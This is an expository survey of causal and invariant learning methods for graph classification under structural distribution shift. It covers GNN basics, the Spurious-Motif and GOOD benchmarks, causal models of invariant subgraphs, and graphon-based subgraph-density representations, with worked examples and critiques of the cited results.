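# Invariant and causal learning for graph classification under structural distribution shift

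## Graph classification and structural distribution shift

Graph classification is the task of predicting one label for a whole graph. A graph is a set of vertices and the edges that join some pairs of them. In the standard example, the graph is a molecule. Its atoms are the vertices, its chemical bonds are the edges, and each vertex has attributes such as the chemical element. The label can be a laboratory result, such as whether the compound inhibits HIV replication. Brain scans can also be represented as graphs, with regions joined by functional connections and a diagnosis as the label. So can sentences, with words joined by grammatical links and a sentiment as the label.

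A graph classifier learns from labeled graphs and then labels new ones. The new graphs may be larger or smaller than the training graphs, more densely connected, or built from different parts. Such a change, called a structural distribution shift (or structural shift), can eliminate most of a classifier's accuracy. A family of methods, most of them published since 2021, is designed to prevent this loss by basing predictions only on what stays stable when the graphs change.

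### From a molecule to a prediction

An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed length in a fixed order, but molecules vary in their number of atoms, and their atoms have no natural order. A graph neural network (GNN) handles both problems by updating each vertex using information from its neighbours and then pooling the results.

Ethanol without its hydrogens is a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen. Each carbon starts with the vector (1, 0) and the oxygen with (0, 1). In one round of message passing, every vertex adds up its neighbours' vectors. The outer carbon gets (1, 0), the inner carbon gets (1, 1) from its carbon and oxygen neighbours, and the oxygen gets (1, 0). A small multilayer perceptron (MLP), shared by all vertices, then combines each vertex's old vector with this sum to give the update hᵥ ← MLP(hᵥ, Σ hᵤ), where u runs over the neighbours of v. The two carbons started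 with the same vector, but their vectors can now differ. After a second round, the outer carbon's vector also depends on the oxygen two bonds away, and after L rounds a vertex's vector can reflect everything within L bonds.

The readout turns the vertex vectors into a single vector for the molecule, usually by summing or averaging them. Both operations work for any number of atoms and give the same result regardless of their order. A final layer converts this vector into a probability that the compound inhibits HIV.

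Training sets the weights of all these steps together. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), seeks the weights that minimize the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(Gᵢ), yᵢ) over the n training graphs, where f is the whole network and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label yᵢ. ERM pools the training graphs regardless of source and favors any feature that lowers the average loss. If most inhibitors in a compound library share a ring system that has nothing to do with their effect, using the ring system still lowers the loss, and the network may well come to rely on it.

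### Kinds of shift

Learning theory supports ERM when the test graphs come from the same distribution as the training graphs. Such test graphs are in-distribution (ID), such as a random tenth of the compound library held back from training. Graphs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as compounds with a scaffold (the core of rings and linkers) that no training compound has.

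Structural shift is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) shift in which training and test graphs differ in size, density, degree (the number of edges at a vertex) or the substructures they contain. *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) created such a shift using brain scans of schizophrenic patients and controls. Every training graph had 264 vertices, while the controls' graphs in the test set had around 40 per cent fewer.

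Shifts also differ in whether they change the association between a graph's features and its label. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for learning on graphs under shift, illustrates this with a synthetic dataset. Each graph joins a base (a wheel, tree, ladder, star or path) to a small motif (a house, cycle or crane), and the motif alone determines the label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of graphs, P(G), changes while the label's dependence on the graph, P(Y | G), stays the same. For example, the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, and the test graphs have paths. Under concept shift, the association between some feature and the label changes. Here the training graphs pair the house with the wheel, the cycle with the tree and the crane with the ladder, at rates of 95 to 99 per cent, and the test graphs do not have this pairing. A classifier that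 had learnt to recognize the base instead of the motif would score very well on the training graphs but no better than chance on the test graphs.

Concept shift is usually defined as a change in P(Y | G), a definition that fits this example only loosely. The motif is part of G and still determines Y, but P(Y | base) has changed. Gui and colleagues also concede that building such a split inevitably alters P(G) to some extent, so the two kinds of shift are not fully separate in practice.

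An environment is a set of data collected under one condition. For molecules, that can be one assay, one scaffold or one range of sizes. Differences between environments in the training data are a clue to which features are unstable. If the wheel appears with the house more often in one environment than in another, while the motif predicts the label equally well in both, a training procedure can exploit the difference. The clue is often rough. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can compute a molecule's scaffold. However, which scaffolds together form one environment is a modelling decision, and for proteins or social networks, researchers have to infer the environments entirely from the data.

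*Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Qiu, Zou and Wang, 2026) gives the common objective for a robust classifier, which is to choose the f that minimizes the largest value of R(f | e). Here R(f | e) is the expected loss in environment e, and e ranges over all environments, including those absent from training. ERM instead minimizes an average over the training environments. Nobody can compute the largest risk from training data alone, so every method has to use a substitute for it.

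### The drop on real molecules

ERM performs much worse on the benchmark's HIV data when molecule size shifts. Gui and colleagues sorted the molecules by number of atoms and gave different size ranges to training and test, which they treat as a covariate shift. They used a three-layer GIN (graph isomorphism network, a GNN that sums over neighbours) with a mean readout and one extra "virtual" vertex for global information. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random inhibitor above a random non-inhibitor, as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 83.72 on ID molecules and 59.94 on OOD molecules, a loss of about 70% of its margin over guessing.

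*Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Zeng and Gan, 2025) reports an average of 27.9 atoms for the training molecules and 12.1 for the test molecules. The classifier is therefore trained on larger graphs than it is tested on, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

The gap of 24 points may not be due to the size shift alone, because it compares scores on two different sets of molecules. Compounds of a dozen atoms may be harder for any classifier to rank, even one trained on them. A random split of the same data, with all sizes mixed, gave 80.86, so the dataset is not hard overall, but that score does not isolate the small molecules. The OOD score also slightly favors ERM, because Gui and colleagues chose the training checkpoint using a validation set of molecules outside the training sizes. With an ID validation set, the score was 58.41.

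Later papers report similar results. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) reports 59.19 for ERM on this split, with a standard deviation of 2.29. Zeng and Gan give 59.94, which matches the 2022 mean to two decimals and was probably carried over rather than obtained from a new run.

Shifts other than size can also cause such a loss. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) compares the standard scaffold splits of six molecular datasets with random splits that have the same training and test set sizes, so the amount of data cannot explain a difference. The ROC-AUC of a graph convolutional network (GCN, another common GNN) was lower under the scaffold split on five of the six datasets. Each figure comes from one run without tuning, so the pattern across datasets is stronger evidence than any single drop.

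### How size misleads a classifier

It is hard to tell which feature a network uses to classify molecules. Bevilacqua and colleagues provide a synthetic task that is simple enough to work out on paper. Each random graph has N vertices, and each pair is joined with probability p, independently of the others. The label is p, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The training graphs all have 80 vertices, and the test graphs have 140.

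Each vertex has N − 1 possible neighbours, so its expected degree is p(N − 1).

| Label p | Mean degree, 80 vertices | Mean degree, 140 vertices | Mean degree divided by N − 1, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.8 | 27.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 39.5 | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 63.2 | 111.2 | 0.8 |

At 80 vertices, mean degree is a nearly perfect feature because it varies by less than one within a class and differs by more than 23 between classes. A classifier that uses mean degree might put its cut-offs halfway between the classes, at 27.65 and 51.35. At 140 vertices, the middle class has a mean degree of 69.5, so the classifier labels it 0.8. The sparsest class has a mean degree of 27.8, just above the lower cut-off, so the classifier labels many of its graphs 0.5. It still labels the densest class correctly, but only because there is no higher label.

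A GNN can compute this feature in one round of message passing. If every vertex starts with the value 1, summing over neighbours gives each vertex its degree, and a mean readout then gives the mean degree of the graph. Averaging over the vertices does not remove the effect of size, because the degree of each vertex already grows with N. A sum readout adds another factor of N, which moves the test graphs even further from the training graphs.

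In the experiment, GIN classified new 80-vertex graphs without error but scored only 0.64 on 140-vertex graphs, where guessing would give about 0.33. Using a mean readout gave 0.63, and training the original version on two graph sizes instead of one gave 0.65, so neither change helped much. These scores are consistent with a network that relies on something like degree, although accuracy alone cannot prove which feature it used. The choice of GNN also mattered, since a GCN, which rescales messages according to degree, scored 0.88 on the larger graphs.

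### Two remedies and what they take for granted

The last column of the table suggests one possible solution, computing features that do not depend on graph size. Mean degree divided by N − 1 is the share of vertex pairs joined by an edge, and its expected value is p at any N. It is the simplest example of a subgraph density, the share of vertex selections that induce a given small pattern. The classifiers that Bevilacqua and colleagues built on densities of larger patterns scored 1.00 on the 140-vertex graphs.

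The other remedy is to find the part of the graph that determines the label and ignore the rest. In the synthetic dataset of bases and motifs, that part is the motif. For molecules, Zeng and Gan give a simplified example in which a functional group, a small cluster of atoms with a characteristic chemical behaviour, determines the property and the scaffold is irrelevant. Methods of this kind usually train one network to select the part and another to classify it. Some related methods keep the whole graph and penalize representations that behave differently across environments.

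Neither remedy suits the task that the other handles. In the edge-probability task, there is no decisive part to cut out, because every region of the graph follows the same p. In the motif dataset's size split, the average graph has about 17 vertices in training and 87 in the test set. If each contains exactly one house, which has five vertices, the share of five-vertex selections that form a house falls by a factor of about 6,000, so the density of the pattern that determines the label is far from stable.

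Training data cannot determine which remedy fits. On graphs that all have 80 vertices, N − 1 is always 79, so a rule based on degree and a rule based on density (degree divided by N − 1) differ only by a constant factor. They can agree on every training graph, with identical loss, and then disagree at 140 vertices. Adding more 80-vertex graphs would not help. The right rule depends on the task. If the vertices were people, the edges contacts, and the label whether a typical person has about 40 contacts, the degree rule would carry over to larger groups and the density rule would mislead.

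Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that infinitely many causal models produce the same joint distribution of graphs and labels. Predicting on graphs unlike any in training therefore requires either examples of those graphs or stated assumptions about how they may differ. The HIV benchmark also depends on an assumption, in this case about chemistry. Gui and colleagues assume that a molecule's size and scaffold should not determine whether it inhibits the virus. Many of the methods express their assumptions as a causal model, a set of equations for how a graph and its label are generated.

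## Causal models of how a graph and its label arise

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and random noise. The sign := gives each equation a direction, so Y := f(C) means that changing C changes Y, but setting Y directly does not change C. An intervention, written do(S = s), replaces the equation for S with S := s and leaves the other equations unchanged.

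The probability of a label when a feature is observed can differ greatly from its probability when that feature is set by intervention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, created Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset with the same three motifs as that of Gui and colleagues and three bases (tree, ladder and wheel). Again, only the motif determines the label. Each motif has a matching base, such as the tree for the house, and the two occur together in the training graphs with probability b. If b = 0.9 and the motifs are equally common, 90 per cent of the graphs with a tree contain a house, so P(Y = house | S = tree) = 0.9. If a tree is instead attached to every motif, a third of the motifs are still houses, so P(Y = house | do(S = tree)) = 1/3. The base has no effect on the label, so the observed probability is higher than 1/3 only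 because the training graphs usually pair houses with trees.

### The model that subgraph methods share

Most methods that look for an invariant subgraph assume some version of the causal model in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The model has two latent, or unobserved, variables. C represents whatever determines the label, and S represents the features that vary with the environment E. C generates the invariant subgraph G_c, S generates the spurious subgraph G_s, and a function joins the two into the observed graph G. The label depends only on C, so Y := f_inv(C). For a molecule, Chen and colleagues suggest that C might control a functional group, while E might be the assay or the scaffold.

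The last equation, for S, takes two forms, which Chen and colleagues adopted from earlier work on invariant learning outside graphs. With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), S := f_spu(C, E). For example, a functional group may be easy to attach to only a few of the scaffolds a laboratory has in stock, so the group influences the scaffold regardless of the assay result. With partially informative invariant features (PIIF), S := f_spu(Y, E). For example, if a hospital scans patients on one machine and healthy volunteers on another, and each machine leaves its own trace in the brain graph, then the diagnosis determines the trace. A graph can also contain spurious features of both kinds.

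In both forms P(Y | C) is the same in every environment, because E does not enter the equation for Y. The forms differ in whether S helps predict Y once C is known. It doesn't under FIIF, where S depends only on C and E, but it does under PIIF, where S depends on Y and so reflects the noise in Y. Chen and colleagues leave this noise out of their equations for simplicity, but the distinction depends on it, because if Y were an exact function of C, S could add nothing under PIIF either.

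Wu and colleagues use a simpler model in which C and S are themselves the two parts of the graph. C may cause S, the two may share a cause, or they may be independent, but in each case S adds no information about Y once C is given, as under FIIF. They exclude the case where S causes C. If the base (S) influenced the choice of motif (C), fixing the base would also change the distribution of labels, and a classifier that used only the motif could have different losses under different interventions.

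### What Spurious-Motif measures

Spurious-Motif has 9,000 graphs for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. In training, a motif gets its matching base with probability b and each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2, so b = 1/3 removes the association between motif and base. In the test set, Wu and colleagues attached bases at random and included larger ones, which raised the average graph size from 25.4 vertices in training to 88.7.

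At b = 0.9, a classifier that used only the base would score 90 per cent in training and 33 per cent on the test graphs, while one that used only the motif would score 100 per cent on both. ERM scored 33.61 per cent, almost exactly what the base alone would give. But when Wu and colleagues trained on balanced data, where the base is uninformative about the label, ERM reached only 42.99 per cent. The pairing therefore accounts for about nine points of the loss, and most of the rest probably comes from the change in size. Chen and colleagues generated their own version of the data and found a similar difference, with ERM scoring 59.49 per cent at b = 0.33 and 49.64 per cent at b = 0.9.

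ERM can come to use the base, even though the motif gives a lower training loss, because the base gives the right answer for about 8,100 of the 9,000 training graphs. That leaves only 900 from which the network could learn that it needs the motif. Chen and colleagues report that most of the methods they compared reached more than 99 per cent training accuracy, which is higher than the base alone allows at b = 0.9. Those networks must also have learnt either the motif or the peculiarities of individual graphs. Memorization is plausible because the vertex attributes are random numbers.

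Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy vary widely between runs on the same kind of data in some of their easier variants. They suggest that some random starting weights led the network to the motif. If so, the data contained enough information to find the right rule, and whether a network found it depended on optimization.

### When ideal training uses the base

In Spurious-Motif the motif predicts the label perfectly, so ERM with unlimited data and perfect optimization should rely on it. Adding label noise changes this under PIIF but not under FIIF. For example, the label could equal the motif's class 75 per cent of the time and each of the other two classes 12.5 per cent of the time.

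If the base matches the motif 90 per cent of the time under FIIF, a classifier that predicts from the base is right 68.75 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent that the motif gives. It is right when the base and the label both match the motif (0.9 × 0.75 of cases), and when the base differs from the motif but the label happens to agree with the base (0.1 × 0.125). Combining the base with the motif does not help, because the base depends on the motif and not on the label's noise.

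If the base matches the label 90 per cent of the time under PIIF, it predicts the label better than the motif, which is right 75 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, Bayes' rule gives the base's class a probability of 72 per cent, the motif's class 24 per cent and the remaining class 4 per cent. Ideal ERM therefore always predicts the base's class, and the motif affects only its confidence, which rises to 98 per cent when the two agree.

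| | FIIF: base matches motif 90% of the time | PIIF: base matches label 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in training, motif only | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy in training, base only | 68.75% | 90% |
| Accuracy in training, ideal ERM | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy with random bases, ideal ERM | 75% | 33.3% |

More training graphs would bring ERM closer to the ideal classifier in the FIIF column, but would make it more certain to rely on the base in the PIIF column.

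In the PIIF case, data from a single environment cannot reveal the mistake because they fit two causal chains equally well: either the motif causes the label, which causes the base, or the base causes the label, which causes the motif. A second environment can distinguish the two if the base's rate changes there while the motif's stays at 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues want to avoid using environment labels, and they rule this example out by assuming that the label predicts C at least as well as it predicts S.

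Ignoring the base can also reduce accuracy. If the base still matched the label 80 per cent of the time in the test set, a classifier that used it would be five points more accurate than one that used the motif. The motif is better only when that rate falls below 75 per cent. Predicting from C minimizes the largest risk over all environments because, if S can change arbitrarily, any classifier that depends on S will do worse in some environment. ERM may therefore score higher on a benchmark whose test set shifts only moderately, even if the causal model is correct.

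In a PIIF experiment, Chen and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of the labels and tied the vertex attributes to the resulting labels. Combining these attributes with an FIIF shift in structure hurt accuracy more than combining two FIIF shifts. This case is much milder than the example above. If the flips are spread evenly over the other classes and the attributes match the label 90 per cent of the time, ideal ERM still predicts from the motif whenever the motif and the attributes disagree. The extra drop in accuracy is probably due to imperfect learning, and the noisier labels may have contributed to that.

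ERM can fail under FIIF even with unlimited data. Suppose that C is either −1 or 1 and its sign is the label, while S ranges from −1 to 1 in training. The rules "take the sign of C" and "take the sign of C + 0.5S" both make no errors in training, but if S reaches 3 in the test set, the second gives the wrong label for C = −1. Chen and colleagues apply an earlier theorem for linear classifiers to this situation, where the test values of S lie outside the training range. They conclude that ERM will almost surely not find the rule that ignores S, because it is only one of infinitely many that fit the training data perfectly. This assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of these rules, but real optimization may produce some more often than others. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the training data do not determine which rule is safe than that a network cannot find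 the safe one.

### Objections to the two-part split

Spurious-Motif satisfies the model because its designers built each graph from two parts. Real graphs don't come already divided, and Wu and colleagues describe a case in which no such division exists. In their example, every graph contains several copies of one motif, the type of motif is the label, and the spurious feature is whether the copies are connected in a line or a ring. If the motifs are houses, nobody can remove the ring and keep the houses intact, because the ring consists of houses. Wu and colleagues place such cases outside the scope of their method. Gui and colleagues also concede that it might be hard in practice to separate the features that determine the label from those only associated with it and those independent of it.

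The equations can still hold when G_c is not a distinct subgraph. To cover the random-graph model of size shift, Chen and colleagues let G_c contain the edges of the whole graph and G_s the attributes of its vertices. This fits their definitions, but an extractor that keeps some edges and drops others cannot separate edges from attributes.

Many methods also assume that the cause of the label is compact. In *CGRL*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this assumption as natural for graph classification, where the signal often sits in a fairly self-contained subgraph, but reject it for classifying single vertices, because each vertex exchanges information with its neighbours. The same concern applies to a whole graph if its label depends on how its parts interact.

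Wu and colleagues argue that the assumption commonly holds. They propose that in a sentence labeled by sentiment, C can be the positive and negative words and S the prepositions and linking words. In a molecule, they propose that C can be the functional groups and S the carbon structures. Neither division works in general. In "a film without charm", the preposition reverses the sentiment. Similarly, a molecule's carbon structure can affect how well it dissolves in water. Ethanol, which has two carbons and a hydroxyl group, mixes with water in any proportion, while octanol, which has the same hydroxyl group on a chain of eight carbons, barely dissolves.

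Other properties depend on several groups at once, or on every atom, as molecular weight does. The model can represent them if C includes everything relevant. But once C covers the whole molecule, there is nothing left to remove, and a subgraph method becomes ordinary training with an extra network. Wu and colleagues' extractor keeps a fixed share of the edges, which they set at 25 per cent for Spurious-Motif and 80 per cent for the HIV molecules. The HIV setting is closer to this case, since four-fifths of a molecule's bonds is far more than a typical functional group contains. But it may simply be a cautious choice, so it does not prove that the cause is that large.

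There may also be more than one candidate for C. Suppose that the only motifs are a house (a square with a triangular roof) and a ring of five vertices, and that no base contains a triangle. The roof then predicts the label as well as the whole house does. Wu and colleagues prefer the smallest subgraph that predicts the label, which here is the roof. This choice works unless a test graph has a base that contains triangles, such as a wheel. Finding the smallest candidate also takes too much computation in general, so they fix the subgraph's size instead.

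The guarantee that Chen and colleagues give for their method also requires the generating functions to be invertible, so that G_c and G_s can be recovered from G, and C from G_c. Gui and colleagues make a related assumption, that different values of C always produce different invariant features. Invertibility can fail if the bases can themselves contain a house or a ring. A house motif on a base with a ring could then produce the same graph as a ring motif on a base with a house. The two graphs would have different labels, so no classifier could get both right. Molecular graphs can lose information in a similar way. Two mirror-image forms of a compound have the same atoms and bonds but can act differently in the body, and their graphs are identical unless they record handedness.

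The assumption that S does not cause C is also doubtful for molecules. A scaffold has a limited number of positions where a chemist can attach a group, and it may rule out some groups. In that case, the scaffold influences which groups are present, and through them the label. Replacing the scaffold while keeping the groups might produce a molecule that could not exist.

### When size is a cause of the label

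In Spurious-Motif, size cannot affect the label because the larger test graphs differ only in their bases, but in real data it might. NCI1 is a set of compounds screened for activity against cancer cells and divided into two nearly equal classes. Chen and colleagues reproduce a breakdown in which one class makes up 62.30 per cent of the smaller half of the molecules but only 19.17 per cent of the largest tenth. In NCI109, a related dataset, the figures are 62.04 and 21.37 per cent. The usual size split trains on the smaller half and tests on the largest tenth, so a model that always guessed the more common class in training would be wrong for about four in five test molecules.

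At least three causal models could produce the association in these figures. Size may affect activity directly, in which case it belongs to C and a classifier that discards it loses information. Larger molecules may have more room for the chemical group that affects activity, so a classifier that can find the group would not need size. Or the chemists who assembled the library may have chosen large and small compounds for different reasons, and the association could disappear in another library. This last model is the only one in which size is the kind of spurious feature that the methods aim to remove.

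Deciding between them requires an intervention, such as lengthening a molecule without changing its functional groups and measuring it again. Comparing ethanol with octanol is such an experiment, and it shows that size affects solubility. Gui and colleagues' size split of the HIV data relies on the assumption that size does not affect inhibition of the virus. If that assumption is wrong, the training and test molecules differ in C, the cause of the label. P(Y | C) would still be the same in both sets, but the training data would contain no molecules of the test sizes, so a classifier would have to extrapolate from the training sizes.

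## Size-invariant representations from subgraph densities

The causal models in the previous section divide a graph into a part that determines the label and a part that does not. Bevilacqua and colleagues instead use a model in which the label depends on a rule for how likely any two vertices are to share an edge. The rule applies throughout the graph, and the environment affects only the number of vertices and their attributes. A classifier that could recover the rule from a graph of any size would be robust to changes in size, and subgraph densities are one way to recover it.

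### Graphons and the size-shift model

A graphon is a symmetric function W that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a probability. To generate a graph from it, we draw a position Uᵥ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each vertex v, then connect each pair of vertices u and v with probability W(Uᵤ, Uᵥ). If W is a constant p, the result is the random graph of the first section. If W is constant on each of a few rectangular blocks, the vertices fall into groups and the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of its two vertices. This is a stochastic block model, often used for social networks with communities. W doesn't depend on the number of vertices, so the same graphon can generate a graph of 80 vertices or 80,000.

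The structural causal model has four equations:

- The label is Y := h(W, Z), where Z is random noise.
- The size is N := η(E), where E is the environment.
- The edges follow from W and the positions, as above. (The printed equation has its inequality reversed, which would make W the probability of no edge, but the examples leave no doubt about what is meant.)
- The attribute of vertex v is Xᵥ := g(E, W(Uᵥ, Uᵥ)). No vertex has an edge to itself, so the diagonal of W is free to encode attributes.

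A test graph shares its graphon and random draws with a training graph and differs only in its environment. The 140-vertex version of an 80-vertex graph therefore contains all the original edges and adds 60 vertices.

The model draws W and E independently, so size alone gives no information about the label. This assumption excludes NCI1, where class proportions differ greatly between small and large compounds. But size helps predict the label once the rest of the graph is known, because W and E both affect the rest of the graph. This is why the same mean degree could indicate different labels at 80 and 140 vertices in the first section.

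### What invariance would guarantee

Let Γ(G) be a vector computed from the graph, and let ρ be the classifier that turns it into label probabilities. Bevilacqua and colleagues call Γ environment-invariant if

Γ(G_train | E = e) = Γ(G_test | E = e′)

for every training environment e and every test environment e′, where the two graphs share a graphon and random draws. Their Proposition 1 starts from a classifier that does well in training. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its predicted probabilities are within ε of the true P(Y | G) on new graphs from the training distribution. If Γ is environment-invariant, the same ε and δ hold on the test distribution.

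The proof takes two steps. First, the label depends only on W and noise, so P(Y | G) is the same for the training graph and its test version. Second, Γ is the same for both, so the prediction and the error don't change. A constant vector would also satisfy the definition, but no classifier built on it could have a small ε.

The first of these steps is only approximately true for finite graphs. Suppose three classes are equally common and have edge probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the observed graph is a triangle, Bayes' rule gives the densest class a probability of 79 per cent. If it is a complete graph on 140 vertices, that probability is practically 1. A larger graph gives more evidence about its graphon, so the two values of P(Y | G) agree only when both graphs are large enough to identify the class.

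### Densities and the three representations

For a small pattern F with k vertices, Bevilacqua and colleagues define the induced density as

t(F, G) = ind(F, G) / (N! / (N − k)!).

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k vertices of G in order, and ind(F, G) counts the picks whose vertices, with all the edges of G between them, form a copy of F. For example, a chain of four vertices a–b–c–d has four sets of three vertices. Two (abc and bcd) form a three-vertex path and the other two leave a vertex unattached, so the path has density 1/2 and the triangle has density 0. "Induced" means that the copy has no extra edges, so a triangle does not count as containing a path.

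When every edge has probability p, the expected density is 3p²(1 − p) for the three-vertex path and p³ for the triangle, whatever the size of the graph.

| Edge probability p | Three-vertex path | Triangle | Triangles as a share of connected triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.384 | 0.512 | 0.571 |

The path density hardly distinguishes the two denser classes, but the triangle density separates all three.

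The simplest representation, the one-hot version, is a vector with one entry for each connected pattern, and the entry is the pattern's density. Patterns that differ only in their vertex attributes count as different patterns and have nothing in common as far as the classifier can tell. The second representation replaces each entry with a learnt vector. A GNN runs on every small pattern separately, never on the whole graph, and the vector for the graph is the sum of the pattern vectors weighted by their densities:

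Γ(G) = Σ t(F, G) · READOUT(GNN(F)).

A GNN cannot distinguish every pair of patterns. For example, every vertex has three neighbours in both the triangular prism and the graph that joins each of three vertices to each of three others, so message passing from equal starting values gives the same result for both. The third representation therefore uses a more expressive GNN, which in the experiments is RPGIN, a version of GIN that attaches identifiers to the vertices and pools over different orderings. The prism has six vertices and the experiments used patterns of at most five, so the extra expressiveness may have made little difference in them.

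Learnt pattern vectors can also help with shifts in the attributes. For each pattern F, the training loss includes a penalty on the distance between F's vector and that of a pattern H with the same edges but randomly drawn attributes. This encourages the network to ignore attributes, but it can keep a distinction between them if dropping it would raise the rest of the loss by more than it reduces the penalty.

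### How large the graphs must be

Densities of random graphs vary by chance, so no useful Γ is exactly invariant. Theorem 1 bounds the variation for the one-hot representation, assuming that the environment does not affect the attributes. For patterns of up to k vertices and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1,

P(largest difference in any density > ε) ≤ 2M [exp(−ε²N_train / 8k²) + exp(−ε²N_test / 8k²)],

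where M is the number of connected patterns.

In their proof, Bevilacqua and colleagues reveal a graph's vertices one at a time and track the expected density of a pattern. Each new vertex belongs to a fraction k/N of all selections of k vertices from the graph's N, so it can change the expectation by at most k/N. Azuma's inequality then bounds the probability that the final density is far from its mean. To compare two graphs, the researchers allow each half the tolerance and add up the failure probabilities of all the patterns.

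There are four connected unattributed patterns with at most three vertices: the single vertex, the edge, the path and the triangle. With these patterns, ε = 0.1 and two graphs of equal size N, the bound is 16 · exp(−N/7,200). A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1, which here requires about 20,000 vertices per graph, and larger patterns require more.

| Largest pattern k | Connected patterns | Bound for ε = 0.1 and equal sizes | Falls below 1 at about |
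|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16 · exp(−N/7,200) | 20,000 vertices |
| 4 | 10 | 40 · exp(−N/12,800) | 47,000 vertices |
| 5 | 31 | 124 · exp(−N/20,000) | 96,000 vertices |

The random-graph experiment used five-vertex patterns on graphs of 80 and 140 vertices, where the bound is about 123. At these sizes, no tolerance below 1 brings the bound under 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the experiments.

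Because the theorem has to cover every graphon, densities often stabilize at much smaller graph sizes than its bound requires. At p = 0.5, the edge density of an 80-vertex random graph has a standard deviation of about 0.009, and a difference of 0.1 between two such graphs practically never occurs. Edge density varies more if W is 1 when both positions are below one half and 0 otherwise, because it then depends on how many vertices land in the lower half. Its standard deviation at 80 vertices is about 0.056, and the densities of two such graphs differ by more than 0.1 about one time in five.

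There is a further gap between the theorem and Proposition 1, which requires exact equality. Nearly equal vectors give nearly equal predictions only if the classifier is not too sensitive to small differences, and the theorem does not ensure this.

Small patterns give more stable densities but carry less information about W. With k = 2, the only informative density is the edge density. A graph with two equal groups, edge probability 0.8 within a group and 0.2 between groups, has an edge density of 0.5, the same as a graph with p = 0.5 throughout. Patterns of three vertices can distinguish them, since the triangle densities are 0.152 and 0.125. Attributes make the choice of k harder. In DD, a set of protein graphs, Bevilacqua and colleagues found around 200,000 distinct attributed patterns with four vertices and kept the 30,000 most common. At five vertices or more, graphs shared fewer patterns,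 so a classifier has less basis for comparing them.

### Tests that fit the model

The brain scans mentioned in the first section come from 71 patients with schizophrenia and 74 controls. Bevilacqua and colleagues set aside 20 graphs for testing, half of them from controls, and deleted random vertices from the control graphs only. They drew the vertices with replacement, so some were drawn more than once and the graphs shrank by about a third rather than the nominal 40 per cent, to 178.2 vertices on average.

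GIN's accuracy fell from 0.74 on graphs of the original size to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A network that had learned to associate sparse connections with schizophrenia would behave this way, because deleting vertices lowers the degree of those that remain. If it labeled every shrunken control a patient and got seven of the ten patients right, it would score 0.35. The one-hot densities scored 0.72 both before and after the shift. The versions with GIN and RPGIN scored 0.68 and 0.71.

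The test set has 20 graphs, so each graph accounts for five percentage points of accuracy. The reported spread comes from ten random initializations on the same 20 graphs, so it does not include variation from the choice of test graphs. That variation could explain why a GCN with a mean readout scored 0.65, less than two graphs behind the best result, but GIN's collapse is too large to explain this way.

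Deleting vertices at random also suits the method because it leaves the expected density of every pattern unchanged, whether or not a graphon produced the graph. Laboratories divide the brain into different numbers of regions (264, about 500 or about 1,000) by drawing new regions rather than deleting existing ones, which need not preserve densities.

In the random-graph task from the first section, an older method that feeds the same densities to a support vector machine matched the density versions' perfect score. The densities therefore account for the success, and the neural network was not needed.

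The block-model task changes both graph size and vertex attributes between training and test. Every graph has two groups, with an edge probability of 0.2 within each, and the label is whether the edge probability between the groups is 0.1 or 0.3. Vertices in one group are red or blue, and those in the other are green or yellow. In training, 90 per cent of vertices are red or green, and in the test set 90 per cent are blue or yellow. The training graphs have 20 vertices and the test graphs have 40.

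| Method | Accuracy on the test graphs |
|---|---|
| GIN | 0.64 |
| GIN with mean readout | 0.85 |
| One-hot densities | 0.50 |
| Densities with GIN and the penalty | 0.98 |
| Densities with RPGIN and the penalty | 1.00 |

The one-hot version did no better than guessing because it treats each coloring of a pattern as a separate feature. Five vertices drawn at random all have the common colors 59 per cent of the time in training but 0.001 per cent in the test set, so the test graphs contain patterns for which the classifier has learnt hardly any weights.

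Bevilacqua and colleagues argue that the penalty is better than hiding the attributes because it can merge red with blue while keeping red apart from green. This task cannot show that advantage. If the groups are equal in size, the overall edge density is about 0.15 for one class and 0.25 for the other, and at 40 vertices these values are more than six standard deviations apart. A classifier that saw no colors could therefore get nearly every test graph right. The comparison includes no such classifier, so it supports the penalty only over leaving the colors in, not over removing them.

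### Sparse graphs and the choice of denominator

A graphon fixes the probability of an edge, so the number of neighbours of a typical vertex grows in proportion to N. But a carbon atom has at most four neighbours in a molecule of any size. A chain of N atoms has N − 1 bonds among N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its edge density is 2/N. Doubling the chain's length halves this density and divides the density of the three-vertex path, 6/(N(N − 1)), by about four. Both densities approach zero as chains, ladders or trees grow, so the representation becomes stable only because it no longer distinguishes one sparse graph from another.

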